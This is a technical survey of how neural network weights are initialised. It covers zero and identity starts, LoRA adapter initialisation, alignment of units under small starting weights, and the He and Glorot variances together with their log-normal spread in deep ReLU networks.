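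On CIFAR-10, Fixup matched batch normalisation after one epoch at depths of up to 10,000 layers. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, a 50-layer ResNet without normalisation had a test error of 31.5% from a standard random start and 27.6% with Fixup. With stronger regularisation, Fixup's error fell to 24.0%, compared with 23.6% for the ordinary network with batch normalisation. Zhang, Dauphin and Ma found that scaling down the weights that did not start at zero was necessary and sufficient for training extremely deep networks, and that starting the others at zero improved the result further.

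Recent papers still set last layers to zero. *NeoMME* (2026), which presents a multilingual encoder for text and images, does so in both the attention branch and the feed-forward branch of every block. *Multi-Head Low-Rank Attention* (2026) found that this choice gave language models lower loss and perplexity than Gaussian weights of standard deviation 0.02. *Drive vs. Decay* (2026) zeroes only the feed-forward part. It argues that a zero attention layer would stop visible parts of the input from informing the masked parts that the model must predict. By the gradient argument above, though, this would last only until the first update that reaches the layer.

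Starting the last layer of each branch at zero does not by itself prevent training failures in a very deep network. *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026) trained diffusion transformers, which generate images from noise, with up to 1,000 layers. When those last layers started at zero, the average component of the features came to dominate in a sudden spike after the branches had begun to contribute. With standard random starting weights, the same failure was present from the start and spread through the depth of the network.

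### Two zeros in a row

One zero factor in a product delays learning, but two can stop it permanently. If both layers of W₂φ(W₁x) started at zero, each layer's gradient would have the other as a factor, so both gradients would be zero and neither layer would change. ConstNet therefore has a single convolution in each branch.

*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (2026) analyses a small trainable branch, or adapter, added to a language model. The branch contributes tanh(α) · A(x), where α is a single trainable gate and A(x) ends in an output matrix. If α and the output matrix both start at zero, all the branch's gradients are zero, because the derivative for α has A(x) as a factor and the derivatives for the weights in A have tanh(α) as a factor. Weight decay does not help, because it leaves zero weights at zero. Starting only one of the two at zero is harmless. In a test on a model with 1.5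 billion parameters, the adapter's gradient and the gate were still exactly zero at step 590 of 600. The three runs that started with both at zero had accuracies of 0.277, 0.557 and 0.607, a spread too wide to show how much the dead branch reduced accuracy.

Double zeros can also arise by accident. In many ResNets, batch normalisation multiplies the output of a branch by a scale that starts at zero, and some shortcuts fill new channels with zeros. In *IDInit*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the weights in the last layer of a residual block had not changed during a ResNet's training. They replaced the exact zeros with values of 10⁻⁶ and −10⁻⁶, which cancel on average, and all the weights then trained. On CIFAR-10, this change alone raised the accuracy of a 20-layer ResNet from 87.01% to 92.90%. Such small values were enough here because they only had to make a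 gradient non-zero.

A zero start can fail even when some gradients are not zero, if those gradients carry no useful information. *Towards Understanding Transformers in Learning Random Walks* (2025) studies a one-layer transformer trained from zero weights to predict the next position of a walk. The model learns to predict optimally when the steps are random, but when the walk is fully deterministic, its accuracy stays at 1/K for K positions, the same as a random guess. With zero weights, attention averages all earlier positions equally. In the deterministic case that average is uninformative, so training never breaks the symmetry. The paper's theorem covers only the zero start. In its experiments, random starting weights could help, but very small ones still made learning difficult.

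### Identity matrices in place of random weights

If a layer has as many units as inputs, it can start as the identity matrix, so that unit i copies input i. All the weights are 0 or 1, yet no two units are alike, because each has its 1 in a different place. This is harder when a layer has more units than inputs.

Zhao, Schäfer and Anandkumar show that extra ReLU units are dead from the start if their initial weights are zero. With 784 inputs and 2,048 units, this affects 1,264 units. If the middle weight matrices also start as identity matrices, the change to each one has a rank (number of independent directions) of at most the number of inputs throughout training, however wide the layers are. In their MNIST experiments, the rank stayed at or below 784.

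The ZerO method fills layers that have more units than inputs from a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of 1s and −1s whose rows are all at right angles. For three inputs and four units, the incoming weights are (1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1), (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, −1), up to a common factor. This gives four different units without any randomness, and on MNIST the rank rose above 784. But for two inputs and four units, the weights are (1, 1), (1, −1), (1, 1) and (1, −1), so two pairs of units have the same incoming weights. Such copies appear whenever a layer doubles a width that is a power of two, as many ResNet layers do. Without noise, they can separate only if their outgoing weights differ.

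ZerO performed as well as random weights. Over ten runs each, an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 had a test error of 5.13% with ZerO and 5.15% with He initialisation, and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet had errors of 23.43% and 23.46%. ZerO needed a learning rate that rose gradually over the first epochs, because most of its weights start at exactly zero.

Pan and colleagues fill the extra units with further copies of the identity matrix, so with two inputs and four units, units 1 and 3 both start with weights (1, 0). Following Blumenfeld and colleagues, they then add random noise of about 10⁻⁶ to the 1s. Their method and He initialisation reached almost the same final accuracy on CIFAR-10 with stochastic gradient descent, at 93.41% and 93.36% respectively with 56 layers, and 94.04% and 94.06% with 110 layers. Their method reached 80% accuracy sooner in the 56-layer network, after 26 epochs rather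 than 34. On ImageNet, the gain averaged 0.55 percentage points over five set-ups. ZerO reached only 90.57% with 56 layers in their tests, which they attribute to shortcuts that fill new channels with zeros.

*IDInit* also states that stochastic gradient descent breaks symmetry, but this is a symmetry between layers, so the statement doesn't contradict the rule that random minibatches never separate identical units. If all layers of a linear network start as the identity and train on the full data set, the weight matrices can stay equal to their own transposes and to each other. Random minibatches end the equality between layers.

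### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a widely used method for fine-tuning large language models, keeps a trained weight matrix W fixed and learns a correction BA, where A has r rows, B has r columns and r is small. Each row of A, together with the matching column of B, acts as a hidden unit without an activation function. B usually starts at zero and A at random values, so that the model initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning.

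Up to a constant factor, the gradient of the loss is GAᵀ with respect to B and BᵀG with respect to A, where G is its gradient with respect to the full matrix W + BA. At the usual start B is zero and A is not, so only B changes in the first step. Its columns receive different updates because the rows of A differ. If all rows of A were equal, all columns of B would receive the same update at every step, and the correction BA would keep rank 1 whatever the value of r. If A and B were both zero, neither would change. *Beyond Zero Initialization* (2025) and *Stable-LoRA* (2026) both exclude that start, and *Stable-LoRA* identifies it as a saddle point.

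Starting with A = 0 and random B separates the units just as well as starting with random A and B = 0. However, Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, found that it performs worse on average in language models. Their analysis suggests that random A with B = 0 allows larger learning rates before the output becomes unstable, so the model can learn faster.

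*Rethinking LoRA Initialization for Robust Asymmetric Learning Rates* (2026) shows that the random values in the factor A enter the output as noise as soon as B leaves zero. At the small learning rates common in fine-tuning, this noise does not vanish as the model gets wider, and it makes training fragile when B has a much higher learning rate than A, as some recipes recommend. The paper proposes different starting values for A and keeps the adapter's initial output at zero. *Stable-LoRA* similarly concludes that the learning rate must be large enough to compensate for the size of the random factor's output.

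Starting weights of exactly zero are not always better than small random ones. *AdapterTune* (2026) added adapters to image transformers, with a random first matrix and a zero second one. Starting the second matrix at zero gave more consistent results across runs, but in one setting, a small model on CIFAR-10, small random values gave a slightly higher average accuracy.

### Pairs with opposite outgoing weights

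Two units can even start with exactly the same incoming weights and separate on the first update, if their outgoing weights have opposite signs. The units then receive opposite error signals, so the induction argument fails at its second step. Suppose two ReLU units both have incoming weight 0.5, with outgoing weights 0.5 and −0.5. For input 1 and target 2, the network outputs 0, so the error is −2. The two incoming weights have gradients of −1 and 1, and both outgoing weights have gradient −1. One step at a learning rate of 0.1 gives incoming weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and outgoing weights of 0.6 and −0.4. The output rises to 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.2.

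Such pairs let a network start with random weights and an output of zero for every input. In *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) wanted a zero initial output because an ordinary random network already computes some arbitrary function before training. Training corrects that function at the data points but leaves part of it in between. For very wide networks, whose output stays nearly linear in the weights during training, they prove that a random initial output with mean zero can increase the expected squared error on new data but cannot reduce it. Their method, antisymmetrical initialisation, makes two copies of the whole network with the same starting weights and computes (copy 1 − copy 2)/√2.

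The factor 1/√2 preserves the neural tangent kernel, which governs how such wide networks learn. For two inputs, the kernel is the sum, over all weights, of the output's derivative at one input times its derivative at the other. Each of the two copies contributes half of the original value. An earlier method by Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach duplicates only the units of the last hidden layer. The two units of a pair then send back opposite error signals through equal weights, so the signals cancel and the layers below receive no gradient at the first step.

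Antisymmetrical initialisation sped up training on a one-dimensional curve and on Boston house prices, and it also gave a much lower test error on the house prices. The method doubles the size of the network, but the extra weights do not explain the faster training on the curve, because a randomly started network of the same size learned it more slowly. The method also worked in a more ordinary MNIST classifier with four hidden layers of 400 units, which exceeded 90% accuracy after one epoch.

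*Reinforcement Learning-based Control via Y-wise Affine Neural Networks (YANNs)* (2025) gets a zero output by giving half of the nodes the negated weights and biases of the other half. With this setup, the first update breaks the symmetry only if the activation function has a non-zero slope at zero, as tanh does. ReLU does not, because its slope there is conventionally set to 0.

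## Random weights close to zero and units that align

Units that start from tiny random weights differ from one another, so the proof that identical units stay identical does not apply to them, but training can still make them similar. In a network with one hidden layer and small enough starting weights, the units turn towards a few shared directions while the output is still near zero, and only afterwards grow large enough to fit the data. Researchers call this first phase early alignment. Xu, Zhang and Zhou (2025), in *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning*, use the broader term condensation for the tendency of a layer's units to gather into groups with similar outputs during training.

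### The equation for one unit

Take a network with one output and m hidden ReLU units, f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼφ(wⱼ · x), where wⱼ holds the incoming weights of unit j and aⱼ is its outgoing weight. A bias counts as the weight of an extra input that always equals 1. Under gradient flow on half the mean squared error over n examples, each unit follows

dwⱼ/dt = aⱼDⱼ and daⱼ/dt = wⱼ · Dⱼ, with Dⱼ = (1/n) Σₖ (yₖ − f(xₖ)) xₖ,

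where the sum runs over the examples for which unit j is active. While the output is close to zero, yₖ − f(xₖ) is close to yₖ, so Dⱼ is nearly a fixed sum of the data points weighted by their targets. The other units no longer affect it, and any two units that are active for the same examples have the same D.

To see how fast a unit turns, split w into its length r and its direction u. The equations keep a² − r² constant, so a unit that starts with |a| = r keeps that balance. If a is positive, then

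du/dt = D − (u · D)u and (1/r) dr/dt = u · D.

The right-hand sides do not contain r, so the unit turns towards D at a speed that does not depend on its size. Its size grows exponentially, at a rate of at most |D|. If a is negative, both signs reverse and the unit turns away from D.

Suppose that |D| = 1 and that a unit starts at right angles to D with size r = 10⁻⁶. By time 3, the angle has fallen to 5.7 degrees, but the size has grown only tenfold, to 10⁻⁵. The size reaches 1 at about time 14.5. A unit that starts at r = 0.5 turns just as fast but reaches size 1 at time 1.3, when it is still 30 degrees away from D. Starting small therefore gives units time to finish turning before the output is large enough to matter. However, it also delays growth by a time that increases with the logarithm of 1/r, and a unit that starts at exactly zero never moves.

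When a turning unit starts or stops being active for an example, its D changes and it turns towards the new vector. A unit with positive a stops turning at a local maximum of the function G(u) = u · D(u), and a unit with negative a stops at a local minimum. For many data sets, G has few such points. In an example in *Compressive Sensing* (2026), a survey that connects that field with deep learning, the units of a network with small starting weights pointed in only three directions after 3,000 steps. The survey also notes that treating the network's outputs as zero is a valid approximation only at the start of training.

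### What theorems guarantee

The simplest case has a linear target and Gaussian inputs. Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, use the fact that a ReLU unit without a bias is active on exactly half of the input space. An input x contributes the same vector to D as −x, so every such half contributes half of the total, and D is the same for all units, whatever their directions. Units with positive outgoing weights turn to the target's direction, and those with negative outgoing weights turn to the opposite direction.

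With four or more units, infinitely many arrangements without this alignment also fit the target perfectly, and gradient descent would stay at any of them. Tsikouras and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent on one example at a time nevertheless brings every unit close to one of the two directions and then fits the target. They assume that the starting weights and learning rate are very small, that at least a quarter of the outgoing weights have each sign, and that every unit starts within 120 degrees of its final direction. For two units, the earlier paper *When Both Layers Learn* (2026) shows that the number of steps needed for alignment depends on the learning rate and the size of the target, but not on the starting scale.

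Differences in the units' starting weights remain as differences in their size. Tsikouras and colleagues show that a unit's share of the output is nearly proportional to (|a| + c)², where c is the starting component of w along the unit's final direction. A unit that starts with twice the value of |a| + c therefore ends up with about four times the share.

For general data, Boursier and Flammarion (2024), in *Early alignment in two-layer networks training is a two-edged sword*, prove alignment under gradient flow for one hidden layer of ReLU or leaky ReLU units, with squared or logistic loss. The theorem has three main conditions:

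- The data come from a continuous distribution, which rules out exact coincidences between points.
- The weights start at λ/√m times random values of ordinary size, and each unit's outgoing weight is at least as large as the length of its incoming weights. The scale λ must be below a threshold that depends on the data but not on the width m.
- G has no saddle points.

Then, after a time proportional to ln(1/λ), all units are still small, and each one is either dead or points almost exactly along one of the resting directions. The theorem excludes units that start almost exactly opposite to the direction they would turn toward, because they can take arbitrarily long to turn. Nearly all the earlier papers that follow training from start to finish deal with data that have only one or two resting directions.

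Proofs of alignment can require extremely small starting weights. *Early Neuron Alignment in Two-layer ReLU Networks with Small Initialization* (Min, Mallada and Vidal, 2024) studies two-class classification where the correlation between inputs is at least μ within a class and at most −μ between classes. With n examples and m units, all units align within a time of order (log n)/√μ, but the proof needs a starting scale of order (1/√m) · exp(−(n/√μ) log n). For 100 examples, the exponential factor is 10⁻²⁰⁰ even in the best case, μ = 1, up to constants.

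Experiments show alignment at much larger scales. Min and colleagues trained 50 units to distinguish the digits 0 and 1, starting from weights with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶. The units were well aligned after about 2,000 steps, and the loss began to fall after about 3,000. The alignment then weakened somewhat, probably because the images only roughly satisfied the assumption about correlations. When they trained only the incoming weights, the network still fitted the data, but the two phases did not appear.

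### What a large start changes

When the starting weights are large, small changes in many units add up to fit the data before any unit has turned far. As the errors yₖ − f(xₖ) shrink to zero, so does D, and the units stop turning. Since the weights stay close to their starting values θ₀, the network is approximately linear in its weights, f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀). The neural tangent kernel describes this regime.

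Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020) found the boundary between the two regimes in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*. If each of m units starts by contributing about m⁻ᶜ to the output, small adjustments to all of them can together produce an output of about m¹⁻ᶜ. In a wide network, this is more than enough to fit targets of ordinary size if c < 1, but too little if c > 1, so the weights must then grow by a large factor. Luo and colleagues prove that, when both layers start at the same scale, the relative change in the incoming weights tends to zero with increasing width if c < 1 and, assuming training reaches a low loss, to infinity if c > 1. They observed the units gathering into groups in experiments, but neither theorem covers this.

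In one experiment, networks with 1,000 units fitted four points. At c = 0.5 the units' directions barely changed and the fitted curve was jagged, and at c = 1 the curve was smooth. At c = 1.75 the units that contributed most pointed in a few directions, and the curve consisted of straight segments between the points. The loss falls exponentially when c < 1, whereas small starting weights slow training considerably.

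He initialisation is scaled to keep signals steady through many layers, and has c = 0.5 in this scheme. Training would therefore hardly change the direction of the units' weights in a very wide network with one hidden layer, if the data set stayed the same size. Networks of practical width may behave differently. Xu, Zhang and Zhou found groups of similar kernels in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, but much less grouping in the first layer.

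### Large starts with weight decay

Weight decay can make units align even when the starting weights are large. In *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation* (October 2026), Xu, Lin and colleagues trained 200 ReLU units on four points of a one-dimensional function made of two ReLU pieces. The weights started with a standard deviation of 200⁻⁰·⁴, or about 0.12 (c = 0.8). The learning rate was 0.1 and the decay coefficient λ was 0.001.

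Decay shrinks a unit's weights in proportion and so has no direct effect on its direction. It acts through the errors, because it keeps the output slightly short of the targets and D never vanishes. Training went through three stages:

1. **Fitting.** The training loss reached its minimum at step 447, with the units' directions still widely spread. A small error remained, roughly λK⁻¹y, where K is the neural tangent kernel on the four points and y the list of targets.
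2. **Compression.** Until about step 16,000, decay shrank the units. K shrank with them, so the remaining error grew and turned the units more strongly towards the resting directions.
3. **Condensation.** Sizes levelled off when the growth due to the errors balanced the decay. The resting directions then moved only slowly, and the angles within each group shrank roughly exponentially until step 80,000.

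Xu, Lin and colleagues prove the shrinking of the angles for units that have |a| = r, stay active for the same examples and are already near a resting direction. They justify these assumptions by what they saw in the experiments. They also compared the run with two others on the same four points:

| Standard deviation at the start | Weight decay | Fitting | Directions at step 80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
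| 0.12 | None | A few hundred steps | Spread out |
| 0.12 | 0.001 | A few hundred steps | All live units in tight groups, dead units spread out |
| 0.005 | None | Slower | Two main groups, some small live units spread out |

Dead units cannot join a group, because they have no gradient and decay shrinks them without changing their direction. Over 80,000 steps at these settings, decay reduces a dead unit's weight product |a|r by a factor of e¹⁶, or about nine million. On three other targets, each with three breakpoints, networks trained with decay from large starting weights also fitted the target first and condensed later, but their units gathered in more directions than were needed to fit it.

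Dropout can separate identical units, but it also makes units that start out different more alike. Xu, Zhang and Zhou report that dropout produced condensation in networks with ordinary starting scales, and that these networks reached a low loss sooner than networks that started with small weights. They suggest that the units left in each step must make up for the dropped ones, which favours units with similar outputs.

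### When similar units help and when they waste width

Like identical units, ReLU units whose incoming weights point in the same direction act as one, even if those weights differ in size. A wide network whose units form a few such groups therefore computes a function that a narrow network could compute. This helps when a simple function explains the data, because it limits how the output can vary between training points. Merging the units in each group after training also reduces the computation needed to run the network. If the units are only roughly aligned, merging them can reduce accuracy, but further training can recover some of the loss.

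Some evidence of this benefit comes from transformers. Xu, Zhang and Zhou trained a model to apply two of four simple functions to a number, with 14 of the 16 possible pairs of functions in the training data. With the largest starting weights, the model memorised the training examples. With smaller ones, it handled new numbers but not the missing pairs. It solved the missing pairs too only with the smallest starting weights, which also produced the most condensed units. Xu, Lin and colleagues compared two runs from the same starting weights and found much higher accuracy on the missing pairs with a weight decay of 0.8 than with none. Condensation and accuracy rose together in both experiments, but this does not establish that one caused the other.

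Aligned units can separate later in training because their directions are close but not identical. Xu, Zhang and Zhou report that the number of groups of aligned units usually grows during training, which lets the network fit more complicated functions.

Boursier and Flammarion show that this can fail. Suppose the inputs are −0.9, 0 and 0.9 and the targets are 1, 0.1 and 1. The two-unit network φ(0.1 − x) + (10/9)φ(x) fits these points exactly. When the starting weights are small, however, every unit with a positive outgoing weight that is active for at least one point turns to the same direction, in which it is active for all three. The network then acts as a single unit on the data and converges to the best straight line, which gives 0.7 at every point. The theorem holds for any width, even in the limit of infinitely many units.

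The errors are now 0.3, −0.6 and 0.3. A small unit with a positive outgoing weight, active only for the input 0.9, would grow and reduce them, but no such unit remains after alignment. Adding a unit with a negative outgoing weight does not reduce the loss, whatever the direction of its incoming weights.

The failure depends on the starting weights and the activation function. The theorem requires each outgoing weight to be at least as large in absolute value as the length of the unit's incoming weight vector, which fixes the outgoing weight's sign throughout training. Without this condition, some outgoing weights change sign during alignment, and the network fits all three points. Networks with leaky ReLU units also avoid the failure on these data if they are wide enough for their starting scale. Boursier and Flammarion found a harder data set on which training failed even without the condition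 on the outgoing weights. They suggest that an intermediate starting scale may be the best compromise.

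## The size of random weights in deep ReLU networks

In a network with one hidden layer, the size of the starting weights mostly affects how much the units change direction before they fit the data. In a deep network it can determine whether training starts, because each layer rescales the signal and these factors multiply. He initialisation sets the variance of the weights so that the average size of the signal stays the same at any depth. In a narrow network, however, the signal usually still shrinks towards zero, and at any width the signals from different inputs become more alike with depth.

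### Why the variance is 2/n

Suppose a unit has n inputs h₁, …, hₙ and no bias, and its weights are independent random values with mean zero and variance σ². Its pre-activation is z = Σᵢ wᵢhᵢ. When z² is averaged over the random weights, the products of two different weights cancel out, which leaves

E[z²] = σ² · Σᵢ hᵢ² = nσ²q,

where q is the mean square of the inputs.

ReLU keeps half of this. If the weights have a sign-symmetric distribution, positive and negative values of z contribute equally to E[z²], and only the positive ones pass through the ReLU, so E[φ(z)²] = E[z²]/2. On average, the mean square of the layer's outputs is therefore

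q′ = (nσ²/2) · q.

This rule is called the length map because q is the squared length of the list of outputs divided by the number of units. It leaves q unchanged if σ² = 2/n. If σ² = 1/n, q halves at every layer, so after ten layers q is 1,024 times smaller and the outputs are about 32 times smaller. If σ² = 3/n, q grows about 58-fold over ten layers.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*, derived the weight variance 2/n. A leaky ReLU with slope a for negative inputs also keeps a fraction a² of the half of the mean square that a ReLU removes, so its weight variance should be 2/((1 + a²)n). He and colleagues assumed that the values within a layer are independent. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski, Tax and Loog (2026), in *The Vanishing Empirical Variance in Randomly Initialized Deep ReLU Networks*, point out that only a weaker property, zero correlation, holds from layer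 to layer. The average is the same either way, but the dependence between units affects how far a single network differs from it.

### The backward pass and Glorot initialisation

The mean square of the error signals should also stay constant across layers in the backward pass. In the backward rule δⱼ = φ′(zⱼ) · Σₖ wₖⱼδₖ, the sum runs over the m units of the next layer and the slope φ′(zⱼ) is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the mean square changes by a factor of mσ²/2 per layer. Keeping it constant requires σ² = 2/m, whereas the forward pass requires 2/n.

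The two conditions agree if all layers have the same width. If the widths differ, either condition is enough, as He and colleagues show. If every layer uses 2/n, the mean square of the error signals is multiplied by m/n at each layer, and in the product of these factors all the widths cancel except the first and the last. In a network that narrows from 1,000 units to 500 and then 250, the mean square falls by a factor of four in total, and adding more layers of intermediate width would not change this.

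The derivation treats the slopes as independent of the error signals from above. In *Products of Many Large Random Matrices and Gradients in Deep Neural Networks*, Hanin and Nica (2018) prove an exact result that justifies a closely related step. If the weights come from a continuous distribution that is symmetric about zero, the singular values of the network's input-output Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives of its outputs with respect to its inputs) have the same distribution as if independent fair coin flips switched each unit on or off.

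Glorot initialisation is older and uses the same reasoning without the ReLU. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, assumed activation functions such as tanh, which have slope 1 at zero and behave almost linearly for small inputs. Nothing is lost at the activation, so the forward condition is σ² = 1/n and the backward condition is σ² = 1/m. Their compromise is

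σ² = 2/(n + m),

for example with a uniform distribution between −√6/√(n + m) and √6/√(n + m). The usual rule at the time was a uniform distribution between −1/√n and 1/√n, whose variance is only 1/(3n). In a linear network, that rule divides the variance of the signal by 3 at every layer.

Glorot and Bengio noticed that even under the old rule, the weight gradients had about the same variance in every layer, although the error signals shrank as they passed back to the lower layers. This happens because a weight's gradient is an error signal times an output. In lower layers the error signals have shrunk more and the outputs less, and the two effects balance if all layers have the same width. The gradients are then equally small in every layer, so comparing them across layers does not reveal the problem.

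For layers of equal width, Glorot's variance is 1/n, half of what ReLU needs. Kaiming He and colleagues compared the two variances on ImageNet in 2015. With 22 layers, the signal at the top should be about 2,000 times smaller under Glorot's variance, but both networks trained, and He initialisation only reduced the error sooner. With 30 layers, where the factor is about 33,000, the network with Glorot's variance did not learn at all. In a 14-layer network, the final errors were nearly equal, at 33.82% for He initialisation and 33.90% for Glorot's. The correct variance therefore matters for getting a deep network to start learning, but there is little sign that it improves the final result.

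### How precise the variance must be

Hanin and Rolnick (2018), in *How to Start Training*, prove that if the weights have variance κ · 2/n, the mean squared length of the signal changes by a factor of κᵈ over d layers, so small deviations from κ = 1 matter in deep networks. In 2018, the Keras library's version of He initialisation cut off the Gaussian at two standard deviations, which leaves about 77% of the intended variance. Over 100 layers, this reduces the mean squared length to about 7 × 10⁻¹² of its original value.

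Hanin and Rolnick trained networks with equal width and depth on MNIST, and measured how many epochs they needed to reach 20% test accuracy, where guessing gives about 10%. A 100-layer network with variance 2/n reached that accuracy in fewer epochs than a 10-layer one, but with other variances, networks had more trouble reaching it as they got deeper.

A wrong variance is easy to correct, however. Without biases, multiplying a layer's weights by a positive number multiplies the network's output by the same number. In a network with ten weight matrices, using variance 1/n instead of He initialisation's 2/n therefore only divides the output by 32. Burkholz and Dubatovka (2018), in *Initialization of ReLUs for Dynamical Isometry*, find that only the product of the layers' variances has to be right, not each variance separately. Hanin and Rolnick add that adjusting the learning rate to the depth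 could also compensate.

For the same reason, changing the variance rescales the outputs of every random network by the same factor for every input. It therefore cannot reduce the relative differences in output size between random networks or change the angle between the signals from two inputs.

### What a preserved average hides

The squared length of a signal in a random ReLU network behaves like a number that starts at 1 and is multiplied at each step by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. One step of each kind multiplies the number by 0.75, so after 50 steps a typical value is 0.75²⁵, or about 0.00075. The average stays at 1 because of rare runs with many large factors.

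A short calculation gives the size of this effect for a network with N units in every layer, no biases and Gaussian weights with variance 2/N. Let M be the mean square of one layer's outputs.

1. Given these outputs, the pre-activations of the next layer are independent Gaussian values with mean zero and variance (2/N) · N · M = 2M.
2. The average of φ(z)² is half of 2M, which is M.
3. The average of φ(z)⁴ is half the fourth moment of a Gaussian, so it is ½ · 3 · (2M)² = 6M².
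4. The variance of φ(z)² is therefore 6M² − M² = 5M².
5. The new mean square M′ is the average of N independent values of this kind, so it has mean M and variance 5M²/N.

It follows that E[M′²] = (1 + 5/N) · M². Over ℓ layers, starting from a mean square of M₀, this gives

E[M_ℓ²]/M₀² = (1 + 5/N)^ℓ, while E[M_ℓ] = M₀.

If all random networks preserved the length equally well, the ratio would be 1. For 50 layers it depends strongly on the width:

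| Width | Average of M | Average of M², relative to M₀² | Typical M, relative to M₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | M₀ | 1.28 | 0.88 |
| 100 | M₀ | 11.5 | 0.28 |
| 10 | M₀ | 6 × 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |

The typical value in the last column comes from averaging the logarithm of M, which turns the product over layers into a sum. At width 10, this average falls by about 0.31 per layer. It excludes networks in which a whole layer outputs exactly zero, a case that *Collapse of Deep and Narrow Neural Nets* (2018) examines.

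Hanin and Nica prove that, for large widths, the squared length is approximately log-normal, so its logarithm is approximately Gaussian. For ReLU, the logarithm has mean −β/2 and variance β, where β is 5 times the sum of 1/width over the layers. At width 10 and 50 layers, β is 25. The approximation is rough for such a narrow network, but under it only about 0.6% of the networks have an M above the average, and these account for more than 99% of that average. The theorem also covers the Jacobian, so gradients vary from network to network just as much as outputs do.

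The log-normal spread also shows that the infinite-width limit can be misleading for deep networks. If the depth is fixed and the width goes to infinity, β goes to zero and the spread disappears. If depth and width grow in proportion, β stays fixed and the spread remains. According to *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies* (2022), the output is then distributed as a normal variable times an independent log-normal one, and this distribution depends on the ratio of depth to width. *Wide neural networks with general weights* (2026) describes the case where both grow together as still largely open.

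### The sum of reciprocal widths

Hanin and Rolnick distinguish two ways a network can fail to start training. In one, the average length of the signal grows or shrinks exponentially with depth. The variance 2/n prevents this. In the other, the length varies greatly between the layers of the same network, even though its average is constant. They prove that this variation grows exponentially with the sum of the reciprocals of the hidden widths, 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + …. The same sum appears in the calculation above, because when the layers have different widths, the product of the factors 1 + 5/nⱼ is at most e raised to 5 times the sum.

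Avoiding the second failure therefore depends on the network's shape. If all layers have the same width, that width must grow roughly in proportion to the depth. For a fixed total number of units, equal widths give the smallest sum of reciprocal widths, so a single narrow layer in a wide network adds disproportionately to the sum.

Hanin and Rolnick tested this on MNIST with five kinds of network, each with He initialisation and at several depths. Three had 30 units in half of their layers and 10 in the other half, arranged in different orders. The fourth had 15 units in every layer, which gives the same sum of reciprocal widths because 1/30 + 1/10 = 2/15. At a given depth, these four took about equally long to reach 20% accuracy. The fifth had 20 units in every layer, so its sum was smaller, and it reached 20% accuracy sooner at every depth.

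It is less certain why the variation should slow training. Hanin and Rolnick conjecture that where the signal is very small, updates barely change the random starting weights, and where it is very large, updates are so large that they effectively randomise the weights again. Their tests cover only the start of training.

In residual networks the width matters much less. Hanin and Rolnick prove that if the sum of the multipliers on the residual branches stays bounded as branches are added, the average length and its variation stay bounded too. Skip connections without suitable scaling are not enough to ensure this. *The Future is Log-Gaussian* (2021) also finds log-normal behaviour in residual networks whose depth and width grow together.

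### Outputs that barely vary over a data set

Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and colleagues describe the same problem using kurtosis, which for a variable with mean zero is the average fourth power divided by the square of the variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a Gaussian and larger for distributions with rare extreme values. They prove that in ReLU networks with He initialisation and bounded widths of at least 2, the kurtosis of each output grows without limit as depth increases.

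For Gaussian weights, their recursion simplifies to multiplying by 1 + 5/N at each layer, the same factor as above. The shape of the weight distribution matters only in narrow layers. At width 10, the factor is 1.5 for Gaussian weights and about 1.36 for weights that are +√(2/N) or −√(2/N) with equal probability. The two factors become nearly equal as the width grows.

From the growing kurtosis they conclude that the empirical variance, the variance of an output over a finite data set, goes to zero in almost every network. High kurtosis alone would not imply this, since a distribution can have rare extreme values while most of its values are of ordinary size. The conclusion follows in these networks because the logarithm of M also falls. Their argument also treats the outputs for different inputs as independent samples, although a single network computes them all.

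Their experiments measure the effect in networks of 100 layers with 10 units each. For each of several random starts, they drew 10,000 networks and fed in the whole CIFAR-10 training set. With Glorot, He and orthogonal starts, and with a fourth start that gives units mirrored weights, the empirical variance was below 10⁻³ after 80 layers in 90% of the networks. With MetaInit, which tunes the sizes of the weights before training, the variance exploded. With ZerO, the deterministic start based on identity and Hadamard matrices, the variance stayed constant after the first layer, because an identity matrix passes non-negative outputs through a ReLU unchanged.

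They then trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 500 steps, with width 10 and up to 100 layers, and with width 200 and up to 500 layers. All the random starts failed at great depth, while ZerO still worked. Even at width 200, the second moment of the squared length grows to about 200,000 times its starting value over 500 layers. The failures cannot all be attributed to shrinking outputs, because the variance over a data set is also small when the outputs for different inputs are large but nearly equal.

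### Preserving the typical size instead

In narrow networks, the average and typical sizes of the signal differ, so the weight variance can be chosen to preserve the typical size. Kogler, Schwarz and Kittle (2026), in *Optimal Initialization in Depth*, do this for leaky ReLU networks without biases. They prove that the logarithm of the signal's length, divided by the number of layers, converges to a fixed number called the Lyapunov exponent. In a typical network, the signal grows if this number is positive and vanishes if it is negative. They also show that the theorem fails for plain ReLU, where the signal can become exactly zero.

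With a slope of 0.1 for negative inputs, the exponent under He initialisation is −0.822 at width 2, −0.188 at width 8 and −0.010 at width 128. After 100 layers, a typical signal therefore shrinks to about 7 × 10⁻⁹ of its original length at width 8 and 0.37 at width 128. The exponent approaches zero as the width grows, which agrees with the usual justification of He initialisation for wide networks.

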